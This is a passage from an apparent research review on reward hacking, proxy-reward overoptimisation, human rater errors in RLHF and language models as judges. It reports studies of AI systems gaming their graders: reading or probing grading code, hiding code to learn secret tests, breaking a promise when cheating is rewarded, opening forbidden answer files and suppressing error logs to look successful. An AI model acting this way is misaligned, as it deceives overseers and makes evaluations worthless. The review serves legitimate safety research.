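Accuracy also depends on which comparisons the test includes. If the worst policy produced only one clip in a hundred, the same proxy would get about 98 percent of comparisons between different policies right. The reward model would look very accurate until training made that policy common.

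Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible, as a share of the whole range:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}$$

The winning policy in the example has a regret of (10 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 1, the highest possible. Fluri and colleagues show that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any error level a designer chooses, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. The error is averaged over the data, so a mistake of 9 points about a behaviour that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data adds only 0.0009 to it. A designer therefore needs a lower error to rely on the guarantee as the rarest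 behaviours get rarer.

### What happened when people and programs optimised proxies

Programmers who write rewards by hand can over-optimise them before any agent is deployed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 reinforcement learning experts design a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. The experts assigned a number to each of the four combinations (hungry or not, thirsty or not) and adjusted the numbers by the usual trial and error.

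This procedure is also a search, and it led to overfitting. Experts chose rewards that suited the learning algorithm they were testing with, although another reward they had tried would have worked better with a different algorithm. Computational experiments without the experts confirmed that the same reward function can succeed with some algorithms and settings and fail with others.

The experts also typically scored each situation by how good it seemed in itself, whereas the agent maximises its total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. These scores rank the situations sensibly. If thirst returns after ten steps on average, an agent that stays beside the water is thirsty about one step in eleven and averages 0.8 × 10/11 = 0.73 per step. An agent that walks four steps to the food,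 eats for six and walks back thirsty for four averages (4 × 0.8 + 6)/14 = 0.66, so the agent that never eats gets more reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements for learned rewards, though its models are small by current standards. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human teacher by labelling comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and used the gold model to track the true reward throughout, which nobody can do with real people.

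They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

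Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. (This β is not the rationality parameter.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is up by 1.25, and falls back to its starting value by d = 5. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the curve, but it still turned down.

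The gold model's standards stayed fixed throughout, but human raters are less stable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a working program. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. Raters accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. They might have caught more errors with more time, but most annotators also work under time limits. Because training selects for the mistakes raters miss, a measurement of their accuracy before training can be badly out of date afterwards.

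A more recent experiment compares search methods under the same rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out later amendments that closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies to score well under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes, and a second model simulated the consequences. Every method had the same budget of attempts. Reinforcement learning found strategies matching 61.25 percent of the historical loopholes, compared with 53.75 percent for repeatedly sampling from the model before this training and 42.81 percent for repeatedly prompting it with a list of the loopholes closed so far. Training helped, but a model that had never trained on these rewards could still find more than half of the loopholes.

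### Models that respond to the grader

The CoastRunners boat learned to repeat movements that had scored well. A language model can also learn that it is being graded, predict what the grader rewards, and act on that prediction. Such a model is hard to distinguish from a well-behaved one, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in program code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.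 If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(\text{grader prefers single}) - R(\text{grader prefers double})$$

A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should get a negative result. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so neither copy can simply imitate them. The researchers checked the method on models trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

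They then measured four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the pull towards the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main sets.

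The researchers found the same pattern with honesty, which is less harmless than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then can't finish the job without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 percent before it had read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that a developer who saw the honest version pass a test would have learned mostly what the model believes about grading.

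This doesn't happen to every model. In December the blogger vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.

One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that training is varied. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in nearly every environment, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework that developers can use to measure which parts of training make a misaligned trait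 more common.

Traits can also spread when the reward doesn't target them at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where z is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the weight that training gives the answer. Suppose half of a model's answers sound very confident, and these happen to get a weight of 1.2 while the others get 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the share of confident answers rises from 50 to 60 percent in one round. Nobody asked for confidence, and the same thing would happen whether a person, a language model or a unit test had assigned the weights.

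### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat in general is much more dangerous than a robot that cheats at one task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that all its measures of misalignment rose sharply when a model learned to reward hack, according to a summary quoted in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in four test environments learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or altering a score field they could reach. Sometimes their ordinary performance held steady or improved, so it gave no warning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes such exploits transferring to new tasks and to other models.

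A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them malformed or impossible to complete without cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the regular version elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

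These findings are compatible if the habit that spreads is doing whatever the grader seems to reward. A result from Højmark and colleagues fits this. When they applied their method to a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the version trained to reward hack and 2 for the unmodified model. But the 2025 result seems broader than a response to visible graders, and the two Anthropic experiments trained different models in different environments, so they don't settle how widely the habit spreads.

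Good behaviour can also generalise to other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health scenarios alone improved results on tests of reward hacking. This is encouraging, but benchmarks are graded too, so a model that had only become better at predicting what graders reward might also score higher.

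### Why many proxies are still useful

Defenders of proxy rewards usually reply that people routinely optimise imperfect proxies with good results. Lee and colleagues trained systems that human raters preferred to the starting model, even though the reward models used in training misjudged between a fifth and a third of comparisons. Skalse and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2022 that, with some care, reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Defenders rely on three precautions: limiting optimisation, collecting fresh feedback and using rewards that can be checked.

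Limiting optimisation works for the reason given by the ten-policy table, where the agent gains by choosing between two policies and loses by choosing among all ten. In language-model training, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected proxy reward} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger λ keeps the trained model closer to the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from the original. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret under penalties like this one. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, stronger penalties slowed the search for loopholes but did not stop it.

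The designer also has to decide when to stop optimizing the proxy. The proxy column of the table does not show where the true value starts to fall, so the designer needs another measure, even if it is too slow or expensive to train on. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

Once the proxy ranks the worst of the ten policies first, fresh feedback will correct it if a teacher compares that policy with any of the others. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents playing *Pong* then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its method of correcting a proxy with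 feedback rules out hacking under the threshold definition.

This depends on the teacher noticing the mistake, which Wen and colleagues' raters often failed to do. Corrections can also push the search somewhere worse. Liu and colleagues added a rule to close each loophole their model found, and the model moved on to subtler ones. Christiano (2026), who helped to invent training on human preferences, likewise says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

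Checkable rewards have the best record on hard problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1-Zero in 2025 with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format, so a persuasive tone couldn't make a wrong answer count as correct. The model's score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek chose rules over a learned reward model partly because it had found that learned models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

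A model may be able to read or alter the checker, however. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to measure reward-seeking. They also cite the evaluator METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. Checkable rewards are therefore safest when the agent can neither read nor alter the check, and when passing it is all the designer wants. The second condition holds for solving an equation but not for making a car journey comfortable.

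Some researchers want to reward the way a model reaches its answer as well as the answer. The journalist Harry Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment by the company Goodfire in which models solved mathematics puzzles and were told not to open a file of answers that they could access. Under ordinary rewards, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalised cheating that a probe detected in the models' internal signals, and says this sharply reduced the cheating. The models were about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. The probe's output is also a proxy reward, and with enough optimisation, a model might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

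## Whether errors in human judgement can be corrected

Views on human feedback differ first on whether its errors can be corrected. If they can, there is less reason to replace people with a language model. Whether they can depends on the kind of error, because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

A random error is one that the same person might not repeat. If each rater independently picks the better of two clips 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of five raters is right 84 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98 percent.

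A systematic error pushes most people in the same direction. If a misleading camera angle leads each rater to pick the better clip only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five raters is right 32 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15 percent. Extra labels therefore only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

People sometimes give conflicting feedback because they want different things, not because anyone has made a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 passengers prefer a fast car and 40 prefer a gentle one. A reward model that treats them as one person assigns the fast car a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. It would do the same for one person with a mild preference for speed who chose the fast car 60 times out of 100. But if the fast ride is worth 1 more than the gentle one to each of the 60 and 3 less to each of the 40, choosing it leaves passengers worse off by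 0.6 on average. More labels would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but wouldn't reveal this loss. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two groups, or give the car two settings.

Asking people the same questions twice helps separate random error from other kinds. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025) gave ten people a test of rational thinking and had them judge twice whether GPT-4's answers to 25 questions were correct. High scorers repeated their verdicts 92 percent of the time and differed from an expert's labels on 8 percent of questions. Low scorers repeated theirs 45 percent of the time and differed from the expert's labels on 34 percent of questions.

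The paper calls the second measure bias, but a biased rater should make the same mistakes both times. The low scorers repeated their answers less often than coin flips would, so their errors look mostly random. If so, pooling ratings should help. When five independent raters are each right 66 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. However, ten people are too few to establish much, and the expert was a single doctoral student.

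### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who watches a video or reads a log has to guess at whatever it leaves out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that people choose according to the reward they expect given what they can see. Standard training treats this expected reward as the actual reward.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the rater reads its log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether it failed silently or the agent never attempted it.

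Suppose a working installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because hidden errors are harder to fix. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 20 percent chance of hiding a failure, and otherwise means no attempt, values it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 3.8 points better, although it is 1 point worse. If the installation works half the time, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0 but looks like 2.4, so the agent learns to suppress errors. It would learn not to only if raters were more than 83 percent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

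Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, and the rater dislikes reading long logs. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the logs anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

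They call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They also prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the raters' feedback but not by the true reward must show at least one of these behaviours when compared with a truly best policy that the feedback does not rank top. The theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not fix the problem.

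### Raters who judge decisions while the model adds up rewards

Even a rater who sees everything may answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. The usual formula for comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less far short of the best available:

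$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best possible policy, so each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. With β = 1, putting negative regret in place of summed reward in the usual formula gives

$$ P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

A delivery van is five tiles from its destination. Each move costs 1 point, entering a tile with a coin earns 1 point, and arriving earns 50. There is no discounting. In clip A the van steps onto a neighbouring coin and back again, for a total of −1. In clip B it drives two tiles towards the destination, for a total of −2. The usual formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A.

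The van can earn at most 50 − 5 = 45 from its starting tile. After clip A it is back where it started, so its best final score is −1 + 45 = 44, and the regret is 1. After clip B it is three tiles away and can still finish with −2 + 47 = 45, so the regret is 0. The regret formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers B.

Most people would probably choose B. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers in a delivery game of this kind, and regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned under the regret assumption also tended to produce better policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what it finds to be the usual practice, in which researchers use real human preferences but interpret them as sums of reward.

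This error can be partly corrected without asking raters to judge differently. Regret and summed reward always rank two clips the same way if the clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Showing raters such clips therefore removes the conflict, but they have to watch much longer clips.

### Raters with mistaken beliefs about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver and a terrible one for a driver who sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the best policy in the formula with the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow. (The dog trainers described earlier similarly judged a step against what they had seen the dog do.)

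The researchers then ask how much a false belief can cost. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained policy. Then

$$J(\text{trained policy}) \ge J(\text{best trained policy}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is expected return. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the mistake costs at most 5 points. The proof assumes consistent answers and an agent that learns each state separately. In a neural network, a mistake about one state can also change behaviour in others.

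The idea was tested on a simulated robot crossing a small grid with cliffs. When the robot moved randomly on half of its steps, labels from a simulated teacher who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when the teacher believed the robot was perfect. The opposite mistake lowered the return by more. A perfect robot averaged 7.92 with a teacher who knew it was perfect, but 3.47 with one who thought it moved randomly half the time. With 10 percent random moves, however, the teacher who wrongly assumed the robot was perfect got a better result than the one who knew the true rate, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

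Real people's beliefs also affected their labels. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car and kept 46 in each of three groups after attention checks and balancing. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. All three groups then judged 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

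Raters' preference for caution is sensible if the car really does crash, so their labels are wrong only when they mistakenly believe that it does. The proposed correction is to show raters a representative sample of the agent's current driving before they judge it, and to update the sample as the agent improves. Choosing the sample selectively would manipulate the raters rather than correct their beliefs.

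### Training the raters

If raters don't answer the question the algorithm assumes, they could be taught to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. Each intervention had a comparison group that did not receive it. Everyone learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the study tested how people express a known reward, without trying to change what they want.

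| Intervention | Raters per group | Aimed at summed reward | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39 to 43 | Labels fit better; better reward learned | Labels fit better; better reward learned |
| Teach it, same game | 10 | Labels fit better; worse reward learned | Labels fit better; better reward learned |
| Teach it, then switch games | 10 | Labels fit better; better reward learned | No change in fit; better reward learned |
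| Reword the question | 9 | Labels fit slightly better; better reward learned | No significant change in fit; better reward learned |

"Better reward learned" means that agents trained on the learned reward reached near-optimal performance more often. The researchers judged this from performance curves instead of a significance test.

Displaying the quantity worked well but is impossible in practice, because it requires the reward that the algorithm is trying to learn. Teaching people to work it out is feasible, and the more realistic test of this was the switch to a new game, with a spaceship and different rewards. The regret lessons did not change people's labels in that game. Those raters found it harder to focus than the raters who had learned to add up rewards, and they rated their own ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the other group. The researchers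 attribute the failure to fatigue. They also note that untrained raters already judged much as the regret formula predicts, so there was less to gain from the lessons.

People who learned to follow summed reward gave labels that fit the assumed formula, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that summed-reward comparisons can't convey. So training people to follow an assumption doesn't help if the assumption is poor. The raters also seem to have noticed the difference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, they gave regret 6.3 out of 7 and summed reward 4.2.

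Rewording the question takes much less work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted people's choices slightly towards summed reward. Even so, two companies with the same raters and clips could learn different rewards because they worded the question differently.

### Pooling trainers and asking for ratings

When some trainers are more reliable than others, a system can do better than count votes. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, estimate the probability that each trainer is right and combine their verdicts accordingly. Suppose a trainer who is right 90 percent of the time calls an action good, and two who are each right 60 percent of the time call it bad. If both answers were equally likely beforehand,

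$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

so the one reliable trainer outweighs the other two. The system also returns to doubtful verdicts and asks about them again. In a grid world with five trainers who were right 70 percent of the time on average, the agent got about 90 percent of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70 percent for an agent with a single trainer.

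All of these trainers were programs that made mistakes independently. The system has no correct answers to check against, so a trainer gains trust by agreeing with the pooled verdict. If three of five trainers share a bias, they will usually win the vote and gain trust, while the two accurate trainers lose it. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance, which rules out the most serious cases of shared bias.

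A better interface can also reduce random error by collecting more judgements in the same time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let users see all of an agent's behaviours arranged by similarity and compare groups of them. Experts expressed 87 percent more preferences this way than by comparing pairs. In a separate simulation with six robot tasks, final returns were 69 percent higher.

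People also use rating scales differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The paper's method, R4, uses the order of the classes and ignores the size of the steps between them, so a person who rates everything harshly does no damage. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

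When each person gave 100 ratings for each of two simulated robots, agents trained with R4 learned faster and scored higher than agents trained with an earlier rating method (p < 0.006). Real ratings worked nearly as well as simulated ones. These results are encouraging evidence that an algorithm can tolerate uneven, variable human ratings. But the agents' scores came from the task's own reward, and the theory behind R4 assumes ratings without errors. If a person were harsh only on one style of movement, the order of the ratings would be wrong and R4 would learn the mistake. Tests with real people are also still uncommon. A review cited in the R4 paper found that fewer than half of the preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024 had been tried on people other than their authors.

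### When different biases explain the same answers

All these corrections require knowing or assuming what the error looks like. Suppose a rater picks the faster of two clips 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, this fits a person who values speed by 1 point and has no bias. It also fits someone who is indifferent to speed but has a 1-point bias toward fast clips because they are more exciting to watch. And it fits someone who prefers the slow drive by 1 point but has a 2-point bias toward the fast one. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that no amount of this data can determine which explanation is true. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an algorithm can't learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

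Knowing how people choose helps correct errors in their judgement, but it is not always enough. When Lang and colleagues told the algorithm exactly what a simulated rater saw and believed, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training had failed. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Whether the rater values these two outcomes differently therefore can't be inferred from their choices, and a reward that strongly favours suppressing errors fits the feedback perfectly.

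Knox and colleagues show that the form of the question can also discard information. Suppose people compare clips of a choice between a safe option that pays nothing and a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. A person who always prefers the clip with the larger sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 11 or 9, even though the gamble is worth taking only at 11, where it gains 0.5 on average, and not at 9, where it loses 0.5. A person who judges the decision would prefer both gambling clips at 11, even the losing one, and the safe clip at 9, so their answers show which action is best. Occasional mistakes can also help if they become rarer as the gap in reward grows, because their frequency then indicates the size of the gap.

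### What intervention can add

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. The user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but the system sees only the choices.

Suppose the user always recognises a success but mistakes a quarter of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40 percent of the time then seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 55 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to succeed 70 percent of the time. The paper proves that this user and an unbiased user whose options really succeed 55 and 70 percent of the time produce identical patterns of choice, however long they are observed. In simulations, classifiers trained on 10,000 histories of each type did no better than guessing. An observer who also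 saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart.

Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures, so they may stay with a poor option for ever. A system can detect this bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user will give up on it while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, after 16 rounds when the system dictated the choices, or 27 when it waited for the user to choose the option, one further choice would identify the type of user about 95 percent of the time if both types were equally common.

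Forcing failures can expose some biases but does not correct them. It can't identify a user who sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures, because an unbiased user would see the same failures. The researchers leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. They did not test any people, and they accept that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

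Biechy and colleagues study people choosing for themselves rather than teaching an agent, but the principle also applies to teaching. Teachers' errors are easier to find when researchers change one thing and keep the clips the same. The crash video changed raters' beliefs about the car, and the reworded question changed the standard of judgement. Researchers could test the effect of partial observation in the same way, without deceiving anyone, by showing raters the full log after they have judged a shortened one.

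An experiment that could settle whether such errors are correctable would need real raters and an objective that the researchers know but the algorithm does not. Researchers can supply that objective by teaching people a reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. Raters would first judge one task from incomplete records, and the algorithm would use a few cases with full records to estimate how each rater errs. The same raters would then judge a second task with a different reward, for which the algorithm would have no full records. People could remain the source of reward despite their errors if agents trained on the corrected labels earned nearly as much of the taught reward as agents whose raters had seen everything, and far more than agents trained on uncorrected labels. If the correction worked only on the first task, the algorithm would need some full records for every new task.

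## How reliable language models are as judges of behaviour

Even if researchers learn to correct people's errors, a language model might make fewer. It might also make different errors, as those who argue for combining human and model feedback assume. Whether it does either depends on the model and on what it has to judge.

### Single steps in a game

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, tested language models on a very simple judgement. In a small game, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The researchers collected 256 single steps, drew the scene before and after each step in text characters, and asked several open models whether the step had achieved a subgoal. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that the models received no worked examples or extra training. The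 researchers treated a person's answers to the same questions as correct. In 171 of the steps, the agent had picked up the key or unlocked the door.

When the prompt named these two subgoals and showed the whole game screen, Meta's Llama 3 70B recognised 85 of the 171 achievements and wrongly reported 3 in the other 85 steps. When the model had to work out the subgoals itself, it recognised 165 achievements but wrongly reported 66. Some of those 66 may be sensible subgoals that the annotator hadn't used, such as walking towards the key.

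The researchers consider the results promising, but the best accuracy in any version of the test was 75 percent, again from Llama 3 70B, and by their count a program that reported an achievement at every step would be right 67 percent of the time. Achievements are also much rarer in real play than in the test. Suppose an agent achieves a subgoal once in 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a judge with Llama's more cautious error rates would reward 5 of the 10 achievements and about 35 of the 990 other steps, so seven out of eight rewards would be wrong. The study didn't train an agent, so it doesn't measure how much harm these errors would do.

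### False rewards do more harm than missed ones

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents with rewards that came from the similarity scores of vision-language models like CLIP. The agents played three games with rare rewards, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Minigrid, a navigation game, an agent with one of these added rewards scored 12.4, compared with 24.9 for the same algorithm with no added reward and 55.5 for an agent with a bonus for reaching new situations. With either of the two vision-language rewards they tested, agents scored lower than with no added reward in all three games, although the gap in *Montezuma's Revenge* was tiny.

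The similarity scores wrongly stayed high when the researchers reversed a recording, added "do not" to the instruction, or showed only the first half of a two-part task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent was supposed to fetch a key but received rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers damaged a perfect reward in two ways. One version left out some of the true rewards, and the other kept them all but added a small one-off reward in some wrong places. The false rewards lowered the agent's final score more than the missing ones did. This makes sense because a false reward gives the agent a reason to go to the wrong place, while a missing reward only gives it less help.

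Their remedy pays only once per instruction, and pays less for instructions that seem to be fulfilled all the time:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[p \ge \hat q] - f,\; 0\right)$$

Here p is the similarity score and q̂ is a threshold set from correct recordings. The first term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of recent steps on which the score reached the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold on 30 percent of recent steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7. This raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the score in Crafter, a survival game, from 9.4 to 8.0.

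### Whole attempts and lost progress on video

More recent models are better at judging robots, but they still make the more harmful kind of error, which is giving high scores to failed attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grip a drawer handle and left the drawer closed, yet got 5 out of 5 from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened the drawer.

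In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) measured how common such errors are by asking 13 models whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.50. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.69. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. The researchers read Gemma 4 31B's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points.

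Reward shaping needs judgements throughout an attempt as well as at the end. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was good at judging whole attempts. It gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice.

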